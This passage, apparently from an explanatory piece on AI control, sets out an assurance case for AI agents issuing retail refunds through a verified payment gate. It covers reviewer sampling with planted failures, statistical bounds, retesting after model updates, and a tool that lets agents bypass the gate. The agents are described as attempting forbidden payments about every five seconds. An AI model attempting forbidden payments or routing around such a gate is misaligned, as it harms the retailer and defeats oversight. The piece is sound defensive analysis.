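| Wrong payments that break none of the gate's rules cost less than $100,000 a day | Reviewers find about $50,000 a day and catch 60% of planted failures, which suggests a total of $83,000 | Planted failures are as hard to spot as real ones | A new kind of forgery, or a fall in the share caught |
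| The gate wrongly refuses fewer than 1,000 payments a day | Clerks re-examine 400 random refusals and find 3% wrong, or about 520 a day | The clerks' decisions are right | A model update or a changed rule |
| A sudden fault costs at most $5 million in an hour | A test in which engineers deliberately exceed the gate's hourly limit | The limit covers every way of paying out | A new payment tool or a failed test |

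After a model update, the retailer can no longer rely on the claim about forbidden attempts and must measure the figures for other wrong payments and refusals again. The proof about the gate still holds because it assumes nothing about the model. Renewing the claim about forbidden attempts takes only 30,000 tests, whereas directly testing a claim of one failure a day would take 518 million. A program can check the results, but it should not be a copy of the gate, because it would then pass any payment that the gate wrongly allows. The fleet could run the 30,000 tests in 15 seconds, but the retailer should spread them over several days to sample different conditions.

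Suppose engineers add a tool that lets the agents issue store credit without going through the gate. The proof still passes, but customers can now get back more than they paid. Someone therefore has to compare the agents' list of tools with the assurance case whenever either changes.

### How live data changes the case

The gate's log gives a running estimate of *p*ᴀ, because most refused payments are attempts to break a rule. The retailer can therefore detect a rise in *p*ᴀ without having overpaid anyone. When *p*ᴀ is one in 10,000, the gate refuses about 17,280 payments a day. If refusals triple after Christmas and clerks confirm that they are correct, the first claim no longer holds, and the bound rises from 17 to 52 forbidden payments a day.

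The log cannot reveal a payment that the gate wrongly allowed, so the retailer needs records that the gate does not control. For example, it can compare the bank's list of payments with order prices every night. A single overpayment disproves the claim that the gate is perfect, so the chance that it is imperfect becomes 1 and the bound rises to 17,280 a day. Littlewood and Rushby say that the whole channel must then be replaced. The retailer should at least hold refunds until it has corrected the gate, rerun the proof and found out why the original proof did not prevent the error.

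If the nightly comparison finds nothing, the retailer can rule out severe flaws much sooner than slight ones. The agents attempt a forbidden payment about once every five seconds, so a gate that allowed them all would produce thousands of overpayments on the first day. A flaw that lets through one attempt in 10,000 would cause 1.7 overpayments a day and would almost certainly show up within a week. A flaw that lets through one in 10 million has a 95% chance of staying hidden for a month.

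After a month with no overpayments, the chance that the gate has some flaw may still be close to one in 1,000. But even if the gate is flawed, the retailer no longer has to plan for 17,280 overpayments a day in ordinary use. It can use the 3/*n* bound to claim fewer than one every ten days.

The reviewers' findings can change the case too. If they start finding $90,000 of wrong payments a day instead of $50,000, and still catch 60% of planted failures, the estimated total rises to $150,000 a day, which is over the limit. The retailer could then hold more damage claims for review or stop paying them automatically. If the findings lead to a new rule, such as a ban on refunding a gift card twice, engineers have to prove that the gate enforces it and test how often the agents try to break it.
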